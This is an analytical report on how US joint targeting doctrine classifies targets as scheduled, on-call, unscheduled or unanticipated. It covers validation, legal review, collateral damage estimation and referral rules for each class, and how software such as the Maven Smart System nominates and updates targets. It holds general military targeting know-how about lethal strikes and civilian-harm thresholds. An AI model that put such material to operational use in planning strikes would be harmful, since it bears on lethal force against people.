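# Whether Machine-Nominated Targets Are Planned or Unanticipated Under US Joint Targeting Doctrine

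## How US joint doctrine classifies targets

Joint targeting is the process by which a US military headquarters selects targets, ranks them, and matches each one to a weapon or other means of acting against it. A joint force draws on several services and is led by a joint force commander. The latest full public account of the process is the 2018 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*. As doctrine, it is guidance rather than law, but commanders must follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. It normally takes precedence over a single service's manual when the two conflict. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 but has not published it.

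Under the 2018 edition, a target is either a planned target or a target of opportunity, and each of those has two kinds. The class depends on what the headquarters staff knew and had arranged when the current round of operations began. Software now proposes possible targets continuously and revises the proposals as data arrive, so an object can change class within hours. None of the four classes is specifically for machine nominations, meaning possible targets that software proposes before any human has validated them. Anyone classifying one has to use the existing classes and the target lists on which those classes rely.

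### From first identification to an approved strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander might engage or otherwise act against. It can be a facility, a person, a piece of equipment, an organization, or something virtual. Targeting also includes nonviolent action, such as persuading the moderate leaders of an armed group to stop attacks on civilians.

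There are several target lists, each recording objects at a different stage of approval. After an analyst picks out an object, such as an enemy fuel depot, it moves from one list to the next as analysts learn more about it and more senior people approve it.

The depot starts as a target development nomination. Staff open an electronic folder for it, with linked pages that hold the intelligence, planning and legal information under one identifying code. At this stage the depot meets only basic criteria. Once analysts bring the folder up to an intermediate standard and it passes the command's quality control, the depot moves to the candidate target list. Everything on that list is still in development and not yet validated.

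The depot may then go through two checks, vetting and validation. Vetting is an intelligence check that the depot is what the folder describes. The 2018 edition makes vetting optional because vetting everything would strain the intelligence agencies. The joint force commander asks for it when the risk of mischaracterization is high or when an object may have both military and civilian uses. Validation checks that the depot meets the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and it normally takes place in front of a board. A depot that passes goes on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list if any restrictions apply to it. A restriction might rule out cluster munitions or require planners to consult a particular agency first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of cell phone towers that the adversary uses but friendly forces also need.

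Being on either list does not mean that a strike has been ordered. A component of the force (air, land, maritime or special operations) must first nominate the depot for a particular period, such as the one covered by a single air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions. The nomination puts the depot on a target nomination list. Staff, usually in the air component, then merge the components' lists into a draft of the joint integrated prioritized target list, or prioritized target list for short.

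The draft list may well contain more targets than the force can handle in the period, so staff draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out. The line is an estimate, and if priorities or available aircraft change, some targets above it may not be struck and some below it may be. The joint force commander approves the list, with or without changes, and the components then assign forces and issue orders to the units that will carry out the strikes.

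All this is part of the joint targeting cycle, which has six phases: the commander's guidance, target development, analysis of capabilities, the commander's decision and assignment of forces, mission planning and execution, and assessment of the results. Staff can run parts of several phases at once. Civilian harm is estimated in the third phase for a target developed in advance, but later and more quickly for one that turns up during operations.

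The no-strike list records hospitals, schools, religious sites and other entities protected by international law or the rules of engagement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that it is not a target list.

The Joint Targeting School still taught the same sequence shortly before the revision. In its *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), dated February, students on a ten-day course in Virginia Beach analyze an enemy system and produce development nominations from it. They then build a joint target list and a restricted target list, turn those into an approved prioritized list, match weapons to targets, and brief the result as they would to a joint force commander.

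### The four classes

Planned targets come from deliberate targeting, which develops targets ahead of time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe them as targets "known to exist in the operational environment" against which action has been arranged.

A scheduled target is one that forces plan to attack at a set time. For example, a fuel depot is a scheduled target if it is on tomorrow's prioritized target list and two aircraft have orders to bomb it at 2 a.m.

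An on-call target is one for which planners have prepared an action but not set a time. For example, planners may know that the enemy keeps a mobile missile launcher somewhere in a certain valley. They have picked the weapon and assigned the aircraft, and the crew waits for someone to locate the launcher. The commander must expect to find the target soon enough for the prepared action to work. Staff plan against on-call targets through deliberate targeting but normally strike them through dynamic targeting, the faster process for current operations, usually those in the present 24-hour period.

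Dynamic targeting also covers targets of opportunity, which meet the commander's criteria but were not selected for action in the current cycle.

An unscheduled target is known to the staff and already on the joint or restricted target list, but it was not due for engagement. Either no component nominated it, it was nominated but missed the prioritized list, or nobody expected it to be within reach. For example, a radar station validated weeks ago might miss the prioritized list one morning. If its operators switch it on that afternoon as friendly aircraft approach, its priority rises and the commander wants it hit the same day.

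An unanticipated target is one that was unknown or not expected to be there, and it is on neither list. For example, a drone crew looking for something else might notice a rocket battery in an orchard. Staff must then evaluate the battery to determine whether it needs a strike in the current cycle. If it does, they use dynamic targeting. Otherwise, they develop and validate it in the ordinary way and add it to a list, and it is no longer unanticipated.

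| Class | On the joint or restricted target list? | Action arranged for this cycle? | Process at the time of the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | Yes | Yes, for a set time | Deliberate |
| On-call | Yes | Yes, time open | Normally dynamic |
| Unscheduled | Yes | No | Dynamic |
| Unanticipated | No | No | Dynamic, if the strike cannot wait |

"Unscheduled" targets are therefore a third class, separate from planned and unanticipated ones. The radar station belongs to this class because it has a folder, has been validated and is on a list, and lacks only a slot in today's operations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that all targets except unanticipated ones should flow from deliberate targeting, so an unscheduled target should have the same origin as a planned one. The strike on the radar station, however, goes through the same fast process as the strike on the rocket battery. Showing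 that a target was not planned does not establish that it was unanticipated, because it may be an unscheduled target that has already been validated.

The definitions also leave a gap for targets that are known but not yet validated. An object may be on the candidate target list, with a folder that analysts have worked on for a week, but still await validation. If the commander wants it struck today, it is not a planned target. It is not an unscheduled target either, because those must be on the joint or restricted target list. By elimination it is unanticipated, even though analysts already know about it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not discuss this case. It matters here because machine nominations start out in much the same position, recorded by a computer but not validated by a human.

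### What the class depends on

The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that deliberate and dynamic targeting are each "aligned with the planning phase in which the target is identified and prosecuted", and neither label describes the target itself. Timing is the main factor in choosing between them.

Whether a target is planned or a target of opportunity does not depend on what kind of object it is. An older edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls it a mistake to link deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. It adds that the air tasking cycle is flexible enough for planners to handle most mobile targets deliberately. For example, a convoy that keeps to a timetable can be a scheduled target, and a bridge can become a target of opportunity when an enemy column unexpectedly turns toward it.

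Timing alone does not settle every case, because staff may identify a target in one phase and strike it in another. Staff know about both on-call and unscheduled targets in advance, and units normally strike both through the fast process. The 2018 edition classifies on-call targets as planned because someone has arranged an action against them for the current cycle, and unscheduled targets as targets of opportunity because no one has. Unscheduled targets differ from unanticipated targets in that they are already on a target list. A working version of the rule therefore has three parts: when the staff identified the object, whether it is on the joint or restricted target list, and whether they have prepared an action against it.

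These criteria do not include who or what proposed the target. The 2018 edition names the usual proposers elsewhere, in a passage on how component commanders, national agencies, supporting commands and the commander's own staff put targets on nomination lists. The classification passage does not mention a proposer, human or otherwise, and it would be a stretch to read it as barring software or creating a special category for it.

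A target's class also depends on the targeting cycle. The fuel depot can be unscheduled on Monday, when it is on the joint target list but nobody has nominated it, and scheduled on Tuesday, when it makes the prioritized list, even though the depot itself has not changed. This causes little confusion when orders are issued daily, because staff can look up what the approved list contained at a given hour. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the joint targeting cycle as a process without rigid sequence or time limits. A proposal that software updates every few minutes may arrive while one day's list is being executed and the next is being drafted, and the rule gives no exact cutoff for assigning it to one cycle or the other.

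### How staff sort detections during operations

Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They take place during mission planning and execution, the fifth phase of the larger targeting cycle.

In the find step, sensors and observers detect something of possible interest. They search the areas set out in the collection plan, which is based on earlier study of the enemy and the terrain. In the fix step, staff turn sensors on the object to positively identify it, determine its location, and estimate how long it will stay vulnerable. In the track step, they keep watching it. If they lose it, they probably have to repeat the fix step and perhaps the find step.

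The decision to strike is made in the fourth step, which is confusingly also named "target". Operations staff validate the object against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, resolve any restrictions, estimate collateral damage, compare weapons, and obtain approval to strike. The engage step consists of the order and the strike. The assess step is a first look at the result.

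According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, staff may run the six steps in parallel, and one aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may be able to complete them all. Planned targets go through the same steps, but mainly to confirm decisions the staff made earlier, and sometimes to change or cancel them.

The sorting happens in the find step. The 2018 edition uses the term emerging target for a detection that meets enough criteria for staff to evaluate it as a possible target. Its importance and urgency are often unclear at first. The evaluation sends it down one of five paths:

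1. It matches a target that deliberate targeting has already prepared. Staff validate it and confirm the planned action, or else redirect or cancel the mission.
2. It is a potential target that needs dynamic targeting, and it goes on to the fix step.
3. It is a potential target that can wait, and staff pass it to deliberate targeting.
4. Nobody can yet tell what it is, and the sensors keep looking.
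5. It is not a target. Staff discard it or enter it on the no-strike list.

A target detected during operations is therefore not necessarily unanticipated. When a drone spots the missile launcher in the valley, the launcher is an emerging target for a few minutes, takes the first path, and turns out to have been an on-call target all along. The five paths also do not match the four classes. Both the radar station, which is on a list, and the rocket battery, which is not, can take the second path. The third path leads to the lists, and so perhaps to a planned strike next week. The choice between the second and third paths depends on urgency and can be revisited in the fix step, when better data may show that an object needs the slow process after all or cannot wait for it.

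"Emerging target" is the closest doctrinal term for a machine nomination made during operations, though the fit is imperfect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list targeting pods on aircraft, radar warning receivers and special operations forces as sources of a first detection, and they use "sensor" to cover both traditional and nontraditional means of collection. A program that only combines other sensors' data into a proposal may or may not fit that description. Under the find step, an emerging target has no fixed class when it is first detected, so somebody has to compare it with the lists.

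### Time-sensitive targets

Targets in any of the four classes can also be time-sensitive. A time-sensitive target is a target, or a set of targets, that the joint force commander has approved in advance for immediate engagement once found, because it threatens friendly forces or noncombatants or because it offers a valuable but brief opportunity. Only the joint force commander can confer this status. Components may propose candidates, and those that meet the criteria but do not receive approval become "component-critical" targets, which may still need fast handling. "Sensitive" is a separate label for targets where the planned action needs review and approval by the President or the Secretary of Defense. Some targets are both sensitive and time-sensitive.

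The Joint Chiefs of Staff require that time-sensitive targets be "fully anticipated and planned in advance", but they expect units to strike them mostly through dynamic targeting, the process for targets that come up at short notice. Both are possible because a headquarters can anticipate a type of target without knowing where or when an individual one will appear. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe time-sensitive targets as normally "known but not located", and give mobile ballistic missiles as their example. Well before any launcher appears, a headquarters can build folders on the missile system, rank it against other priorities, and decide how much risk to civilians and friendly forces the commander will accept and which component will act.

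Two other examples in the 2018 edition may differ in whether the staff already knew of the target. The first is an enemy leader whom the force has been seeking and has just located. The staff know the individual, who may have been on a list for months, and only the place and time are new. The second is a vessel carrying weapons of mass destruction that someone has just detected heading toward the force. If nobody knew of that ship before, it is on no list and is an unanticipated target by the definitions, although the commander foresaw ships of its kind and approved action against them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not reconcile the two descriptions. Similarly, if software searched imagery for an approved type of launcher, each hit would be an instance of something the commander anticipated, but quite possibly an object on no target list.

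The 2018 edition is inconsistent about how to engage time-sensitive targets. An early passage states that units "must" engage them through dynamic targeting, but a later one allows either deliberate or dynamic targeting and notes only that such targets tend to need dynamic targeting. The later passage is more workable, as an example in the older edition of the U.S. Air Force's targeting publication shows. In it, a land commander wants a bridge destroyed at a certain moment to trap an enemy force. The strike is planned in advance, but the bridge is still time-sensitive. If the enemy moves faster than expected and is about to use the bridge for an attack, the commander may want the target's status changed, and the bridge remains time-sensitive throughout. A rule that such targets "must" go through dynamic targeting would rule out the strike as originally planned.

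### Older labels and the 2026 revision

The vocabulary has changed more than the scheme. The 2002 edition of the joint publication divided targets into planned and immediate ones. The 2007 edition named the two processes deliberate and dynamic targeting, and the 2013 edition kept those names. Known targets outside the current plan used to be called "unplanned", but by 2018 the term was "unscheduled". The newer term is better, because a validated target with a finished folder is unplanned only in the sense that it has no slot in the current cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's summary of changes since January 2013 lists revised staff roles and new material on nonlethal effects, among other changes, but doesn't mention the four classes, which suggests that the 2018 drafters did not think they were changing the scheme.

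Less is certain about the April 2026 revision. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a report by Bloomberg, whose journalists had seen internal documents. According to that report, the existing rules are based on the assumption that a human operator initiates each action, while the new text allows for the possibility that AI systems could start certain steps under human supervision. A Joint Staff representative told Bloomberg that the revision had been in preparation for several years and incorporated lessons from operations and advances in AI. A Pentagon official added that the department's AI tools do not autonomously select and strike targets.

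That contrast resembles one from debates about autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that a human "in the loop" roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, in which a weapon engages only what an operator has selected. A human "on the loop" supervises a system that can act alone, and can step in. Those categories come from a directive on weapon systems and fit a six-step staff process poorly. Software that starts the find step by steering a sensor toward a suspicious shape has a much smaller role than software that starts the engage step, and Amoussou does not specify which steps the revision has in mind. The official's assurance also fits a wide range of practice. A program that drafts a nomination and waits for a human to validate it does not select or strike anything autonomously, but it may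 still have shaped most of what the human sees.

The other public evidence of the new doctrine is the Air Force's new edition of its own targeting publication, released on May 1, 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter, reports that the new edition incorporates updates from the joint publication, including 50 revised definitions, as well as recent changes to dynamic targeting. The new edition also adds requirements on reducing and responding to civilian harm, defines the Air Force's own term "target custody", and clarifies how targets move through the six stages of the air tasking cycle. It also "reinforces dynamic targeting as a process rather than a mission type". This is consistent with the 2018 joint edition, whose six steps already apply to both planned targets and targets of opportunity. It also discourages speaking of "a dynamic target" as if it were a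 kind of object.

The newsletter does not identify which joint edition the 50 definitions come from. The new edition is likely, since the release came only weeks after the April approval, but service manuals take a long time to write, and the Air Force may have worked from drafts or an earlier text. Neither the newsletter nor Amoussou's account mentions the scheduled, on-call, unscheduled or unanticipated classes. Because 50 definitions were revised, any of the four could have been changed or removed, and no public statement has confirmed that they remain.

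## What approvals, legal review and collateral-damage checks each class receives

Under the 2018 edition of the joint publication, a target in any of the four classes must pass validation before a strike. Every class is also subject to the law of war, the rules of engagement, the general standards for developing a target, and a collateral damage estimate, which is a structured assessment of the risk that a strike poses to civilians and civilian objects. The class affects how much time the staff have, how detailed the target's file is, and the order in which the staff complete the steps. It also affects whether the joint force commander approved the particular target on a list or delegated the decision in advance.

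The table lists the checks for the four earlier examples. In it, "commander" means the joint force commander, and "lawyer" means the staff judge advocate, the military lawyer who advises that commander. The "target step" is the fourth step of dynamic targeting, in which someone decides whether to strike.

| Class | Vetting | Validation | Approval of the prioritized list | Engagement authority | Legal advice | Collateral damage estimate | Referral to the Secretary of Defense or President |
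|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled (fuel depot) | Optional; intelligence agencies do it before validation if the commander asks | By a board before listing; staff confirm it before the strike | By the commander or a delegate, for each period | Components issue orders after the list is approved | Lawyer reviews target selection and force assignment, and is available during the strike | By trained analysts during planning; staff update it when assigning forces | Before the strike, if it meets the sensitive-target criteria |
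| On-call (missile launcher) | Optional, as for the depot | By a board before listing; staff confirm it once they find the launcher | By the commander or a delegate, for each period | Whoever holds the authority orders the strike once staff find the launcher | Lawyer reviews the plan, and is available when the launcher appears | During planning; staff check it against the actual location | Same criteria; staff can seek approval while planning |
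| Unscheduled (radar station) | Optional, before listing | By a board before listing; operations staff check again in the target step | None for this cycle | Whoever holds the authority under the commander's guidance, in the target step | Lawyer is available and should be consulted | In the target step | Same criteria, with less time |
| Unanticipated (rocket battery) | Optional, with little time for it | By operations staff in the target step, with no earlier check | None | Whoever holds the authority under the commander's guidance, in the target step | Lawyer is available and should be consulted | In the target step, perhaps by a shortened method | Same criteria, with less time |

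Much of the detail behind the table comes from three instructions from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and not all of their current text is public. Instruction 3370.01 covers target development. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page version from May 2016. Instruction 3160.01 covers the no-strike list and collateral damage. A public version, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015), is out of date. An August course syllabus (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2026) cites a version dated July 31, 2024, so the thresholds and procedures may have changed. Instruction 3122.06 covers sensitive targets. Its title is separately marked unclassified, which usually means that the text is classified, but other publications describe what the instruction does.

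### Development standards, vetting and validation

Under Instruction 3370.01, an object can be validated as a target only if its function is tied to the commander's objectives and it meets law-of-war requirements. According to Aftergood, the 2016 version gives the example of a terrorist network, which is the adversary and cannot itself be a target, although a front company that ships lethal aid for it can be. The same test applies whether analysts have studied the company for a year or just discovered it.

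The amount of detail in a target's file varies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide each target's development into basic, intermediate and advanced stages, each with a minimum set of data. Only targets that a component has nominated, or that are on the prioritized list, should need the advanced stage, which includes more exact calculations of each weapon's effects. The rocket battery may have no file when the drone crew reports it.

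The 2018 edition defines a fully developed target in two ways. The passage on target development requires that the target has completed all three stages and that there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for a strike. The passage on dynamic targeting requires only sufficient intelligence. A rocket battery found an hour ago could meet only the second definition. That definition holds fast strikes to the same general standard of diligence but sets no minimum amount of evidence, so two officers could disagree about whether ten minutes of drone video is enough.

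When the commander asks for vetting, the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate leads a group that should include the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the Central Intelligence Agency, among others. The agencies' answers do not limit the commander's authority to strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the answers are meant to clarify the risk and that the agencies do not share it.

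The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe validation as a check on "vetted" targets, even though vetting is optional, and they use the same word when describing validation in the target step. Read literally, this would bar a strike on any target that had not been vetted, including most unanticipated ones. It makes more sense to read "vetted" as "vetted if the commander asked for it".

There is some reason to worry about vetting being optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff report in a footnote to the 2015 instruction that, according to feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. Vetting is meant to catch a closely related error. Every class does need positive identification, which rests on observing the target's characteristics, for example by sight or from its electronic signals. If staff cannot establish it, the collateral damage analysis stops. However,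 positive identification may confirm only that the building in view is the one in the file, not that the file is right about what the building is for.

A board first validates the depot, the launcher and the radar station. During execution, staff check whether a planned target still serves the commander's objectives, whether its location is accurate, and how the strike would affect other friendly operations. The radar station is checked a second time in the target step. The rocket battery is validated only in that step, by operations staff under time pressure. In validation, therefore, unanticipated targets differ most from the other three classes, and unscheduled targets are closer to planned targets than to unanticipated ones.

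### Approving the list and ordering the strike

The joint force commander can delegate both validation and approval of the prioritized list, and should state both delegations in the targeting guidance issued in the first phase of the cycle. A joint targeting coordination board usually integrates the components' plans. The deputy commander, the operations director or a component commander normally chairs the board, which may approve the list if the commander has given it that power. Even a planned target may therefore reach an aircrew without the joint force commander having personally considered it.

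The board deals with future operations. A sample agenda from the Joint Chiefs of Staff covers operations up to 72 hours ahead and ends with approval of the target list. By the day of execution, the units already have their orders. Changes in priority then normally go through the operations directorate, and component commanders can usually make changes that current conditions require, provided they stay within the joint force commander's guidance and intent.

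Approval of the list is separate from engagement authority, which is the power to order a strike on a particular target. For a scheduled target, the two are closely linked because the components turn the approved plan into orders for particular units. For a target of opportunity, no one has approved a strike for the current cycle, and the decision in the target step must instead follow the guidance of the joint force commander and the component commander. The 2018 edition does not specify the rank or position of the person who must make that decision.

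For time-sensitive targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff say the joint force commander should define engagement authority in advance. The command post with the best information and direct communications to the crew should have the authority to plan and order the strike. The commander should also explain how much risk is acceptable, because an officer on the scene may have to act before everyone has been consulted. When one aircraft can both find and attack a target, coordination and approval may be "much abbreviated".

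For example, a joint force commander might authorize the air component commander to approve strikes on rocket artillery as long as the estimated risk to civilians stays below a set level. When the drone crew finds the battery, the air component commander can then approve the strike without seeking higher approval. The joint force commander has decided on a type of target and a level of risk. For the depot, the commander or a delegate approved a list that included that depot.

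Urgency can also remove a step for objects on the no-strike list. Suppose an enemy unit moves rocket launchers into a school. Under the 2015 version of Instruction 3160.01, the combatant command, which is responsible for US forces in a region, must normally take the school off the no-strike list and put it on the joint or restricted target list before a strike. However, the school does not have to be on a target list first if intelligence confirms the military use and the strike is time-sensitive, or if friendly troops are taking fire from the building. This exception does not apply if the Secretary of Defense has expressly limited the authority to use it.

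In the 2009 version of their instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2009) required staff to check both deliberate and dynamic targets against the latest no-strike list before an attack. The 2015 version still requires the check, but for targets in general, without mentioning the two types.

### What the commander's lawyer does

In the 2018 edition, validation of dynamic targets in the target step covers the law of war and the rules of engagement. The edition therefore does not support the common belief that these targets skip legal review for lack of time.

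The belief is closer to the truth if "legal review" means that a lawyer personally examines each target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff assign the check in the target step to operations personnel. They write that the staff judge advocate or a representative "must be immediately available and should be consulted at all levels of command", in both planning and execution. They use "must" for availability and the weaker "should" for consultation. An operations officer who validates the rocket battery without calling the lawyer would depart from recommended practice, but it is hard to argue from this sentence alone that the officer would have broken a requirement.

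Planned targets routinely get more of a lawyer's time. The staff judge advocate reviews target selection and the assignment of forces for legal compliance, and points out related problems such as environmental harm. Both tasks belong mainly to the slower cycle. The lawyer also advises on agreements with host nations and on how to interpret the rules of engagement. For every class of target, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell staff to consult the lawyer when civilians are intermingled with the target or the enemy is using them as human shields.

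The 2018 edition does not require a lawyer's signature for any of the four classes. It also does not give the lawyer a veto, since the lawyer's role is to advise the commander, who decides. Local orders have to settle most of the practical questions, including whether a lawyer sits on the operations floor, whether strikes above a certain risk need a lawyer's written opinion, and what happens when the lawyer and the operations officer disagree. Two headquarters could both follow the joint publication and answer these questions quite differently.

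### How staff estimate collateral damage

The method in the 2015 version of Instruction 3160.01 begins with the collateral effects radius, which is how far from the point of impact a weapon might harm civilians or damage civilian buildings beyond a set threshold. Analysts draw that radius around the aimpoint or the outline of the target to get the collateral hazard area. They then look for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside it.

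The radius allows for error as well as for the effects of the warhead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff combine two kinds of error:

Total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

Delivery error is the radius around the aimpoint within which 90 percent of weapons should land. Target location error is the radius around the recorded coordinates within which the target lies 90 percent of the time. If the delivery error is 6 meters and the location error is 8 meters, the total error is 10 meters. If hurried work raises the location error to 15 meters, the total rises to about 16 meters. The published radii already include an assumed error, so an estimate will be too optimistic if the target's position is less accurate than assumed.

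The analysis has up to five levels:

1. **Initial analysis.** The analyst confirms that someone has positively identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow the strike, then applies a single radius large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory.
2. **General analysis for precision-guided munitions.** The analyst uses a radius for guided weapons.
3. **Weaponeering analysis.** The analyst considers particular weapons and how they would be used, including unguided bombs and artillery.
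4. **Refined analysis.** The analyst adds restrictions. A guided bomb, for example, must explode underground or inside the target building, which absorbs most of the fragments.
5. **Casualty analysis.** The analyst estimates how many civilians the strike would kill or injure, using population density and any better intelligence about who is there.

At each level, if the hazard area contains no civilian objects, the result is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise the result is "high" and the analyst goes to the next level. A depot in open desert might get a low result at the first level, and the strike could then go ahead without tactical restrictions. If there is a farmhouse nearby, the analyst might need the fourth level to get a low result, and the crew would have to use the fuze setting that result depends on. A target with both military and civilian uses, such as a power station,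 always requires a casualty analysis.

A "low" estimate still allows some risk. At the first three levels, the threshold is a 10 percent chance of serious wounds to an unprotected person standing in the open. At the fourth, it is blast damage to 1 percent of a civilian structure. The estimate also leaves out weapon malfunctions and people whose presence analysts cannot predict, such as passing pedestrians and drivers. The restrictions have drawbacks too, since a bomb set to explode underground may do less damage to the target, and a prescribed direction of attack may take the crew closer to enemy defenses.

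The level reached is a rough measure of risk, and higher levels tend to require more senior approval. However, the instruction has no fixed table matching levels to ranks. Each operation's rules of engagement, along with guidance from the President and the Secretary of Defense, determine who may decide and at what threshold. If neither the President nor the Secretary has issued guidance, combatant commanders can set their own thresholds. A colonel might therefore be able to approve a given result in one operation but have to send it to a general in another.

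In the 2015 version, if the casualty estimate exceeds the noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value, a number set in the rules of engagement, the result is "5-High", the top of the scale, and the target becomes a sensitive target. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed the cutoff value from doctrine in 2018. This is consistent with the 2018 joint publication, in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that casualty numbers alone will not determine whether to authorize a strike or send the decision to a higher authority.

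Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who advised the Chairman on human rights from 2016 to 2018, told Defense Daily that the cutoff forced a conversation about how many civilian casualties were acceptable before an operation began. The Department of Defense says that its estimates are rigorous and that it regularly updates the method. The cutoff was also less rigid than it sounds, since Lloyd Austin, according to Defense Daily, was known for giving commanders flexibility when a cutoff would have blocked a strike they wanted. Holewinski's point still has some merit, because outsiders have more trouble telling when a decision needs approval from above the theater command if the published method gives no cutoff.

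### Estimates made in a hurry

The Joint Chiefs of Staff designed the method so that a trained analyst can use it quickly, with or without software. When even that takes too long, the 2015 instruction allows a "field" estimate. An aircrew, forward observer or air strike controller, rather than a certified analyst in an operations center, makes this estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs call it a degraded form of the method and warn that it can increase the risk.

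Combatant commanders decide who may use field estimates. They should ensure that the estimator uses the standard tables and that at least one person in the approval chain is a certified analyst. Someone should also record the estimate for later review. Field estimates typically cannot use the fourth level, so the crew may be unable to show that a buried or contained explosion would make the strike acceptable. If there are houses near the rocket battery, a field estimate might come out high when a full analysis would have come out low. The crew may then have to change weapons, wait or ask for a fuller analysis.

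The August syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff describes a five-day certification course of about 40 hours, including 12 hours of practical exercises.

Planned targets get more thorough analysis, but they can have timing problems too, because estimates go out of date. Under the 2015 instruction, images used for an estimate should normally be no more than 90 days old, though the joint force commander can extend this to 180 days if intelligence gives no sign of change nearby. An estimate for the depot could therefore rest on an image taken before a family moved into the farmhouse, while a drone may be providing live video of the orchard around the battery.

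Collateral damage is harder to estimate for a moving target because the analyst has to judge where the target will be when the weapon arrives. That depends on the target's speed, the weapon's flight time and any delay before release. The Joint Chiefs of Staff permit analysts to draw the radius around civilian objects along the expected route instead of around the target. A strike then rates as high at that level if the target would be inside one of those circles when the weapon explodes.

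Some strikes need no formal estimate, depending on the weapon rather than the target's class. The exemption covers direct-fire weapons such as tank guns, as well as direct-fire aircraft weapons of 105 millimeters or less. The method also does not cover cyber operations, for which the instruction directs commands to develop their own approach. Commanders must still consider whether such attacks are lawful. The instruction also preserves the right of self-defense and states that the method should not be the sole reason for delaying fire on a lawful target.

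### Referral to the Secretary of Defense or the President

Sensitive targets go through a separate process, sensitive target approval and review, under Instruction 3122.06. The joint force's operations directorate starts and coordinates it, and the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate provides expertise on the target during the review.

Combatant commanders normally write the criteria for sensitive targets into plans, orders or rules of engagement. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a target may be sensitive because a strike has a high probability of collateral damage, could cause a diplomatic dispute or environmental harm, or might provoke a hostile public reaction. Under the 2015 instruction on collateral damage, a target is also sensitive if planners cannot keep a weapon's effects from crossing an international border, even if there are no buildings on the other side.

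The criteria apply to all four classes. A headquarters can seek approval for the missile launcher days before it appears, but if the rocket battery meets the same criteria, there may be only minutes to seek it. The 2018 edition gives the example of a time-sensitive ballistic missile site whose collateral damage estimate exceeds the limits in the rules of engagement. It does not explain how a decision from Washington would arrive in time. Instruction 3122.06 may contain a faster procedure. Otherwise, staff can try to reduce the estimate by changing the weapon, the fuze or the aimpoint, or hold the strike.

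### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent changes affecting who may approve a strike came from outside the joint publication. In February 2025, CBS News reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had eased limits on air strikes and special operations raids outside conventional battlefields. The change reduced oversight from Washington and widened the range of people commanders could target. For those operations, it moves some decisions from the last column of the table to the column on engagement authority. This required no change in doctrine, because the 2018 edition already leaves thresholds and delegation to policy, orders and the rules of engagement.

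Hegseth also removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force that month. The removals did not change what the joint publication requires of a staff judge advocate. In March 2025, major US newspapers reported that the Pentagon planned to close the offices it had set up to reduce civilian harm. Those offices had no part in approving individual targets under the 2018 edition, so closing them would not remove any cell from the table, but it could weaken the research and training that support the estimates.

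Written requirements on civilian harm have grown in at least one service, the Air Force, with its new targeting publication of May 2026, while policy for some operations has given commanders more freedom. The unpublished joint revision of April 2026 could have changed any column of the table, including who validates a target and when.

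## How software nominates targets and updates them

Software nominates a target by turning a sensor reading into a record that a person can review. When new data arrive, the software may revise the object's position, its rank or the weapon recommended against it. Most of these revisions do not change the target's doctrinal class. The main US system for this work is the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that displays military data on a shared map.

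### From a sensor reading to an operator's screen

Suppose a satellite, rather than a drone crew, first picks up the rocket battery in the orchard. A computer-vision model trained on labeled images scans the picture and marks a patch that looks like a military vehicle. In Maven, such a detection appears inside a yellow box on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

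The model then gives the object a label, such as "rocket launcher", and typically a confidence score between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose the minimum score, or threshold, for showing a detection. Lowering the threshold reveals more launchers but also produces more false alarms.

A high score can still be misleading when real targets are rare. Suppose 1 in 100 large vehicles in an area is a launcher, and the model flags 90 percent of launchers and 5 percent of other vehicles. Among 10,000 vehicles, it would flag 90 launchers and 495 others, so only about 15 percent of flagged vehicles would be launchers. Error rates also change with conditions. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it.

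Next, the software compares the detection with existing records. It updates the record that matches, or creates a new one if none does. This step matters most for the doctrinal class, which depends partly on whether the object is already on a target list. Matching is fairly easy for a radar station that has stood in the same place for years, but much harder for a launcher that may have driven 20 kilometers since anyone last saw it, particularly if the enemy has dozens of the same model.

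The software can make two kinds of matching error. It might attach the newly found battery to the record of a different battery that a board validated last month, so that the new one wrongly appears validated. Or it might fail to recognize a listed launcher and open a second record, so that a known target looks unanticipated. An identifying number does not prove that a target has been validated, because command systems can hold numbers for candidate targets too, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff note in the 2018 edition.

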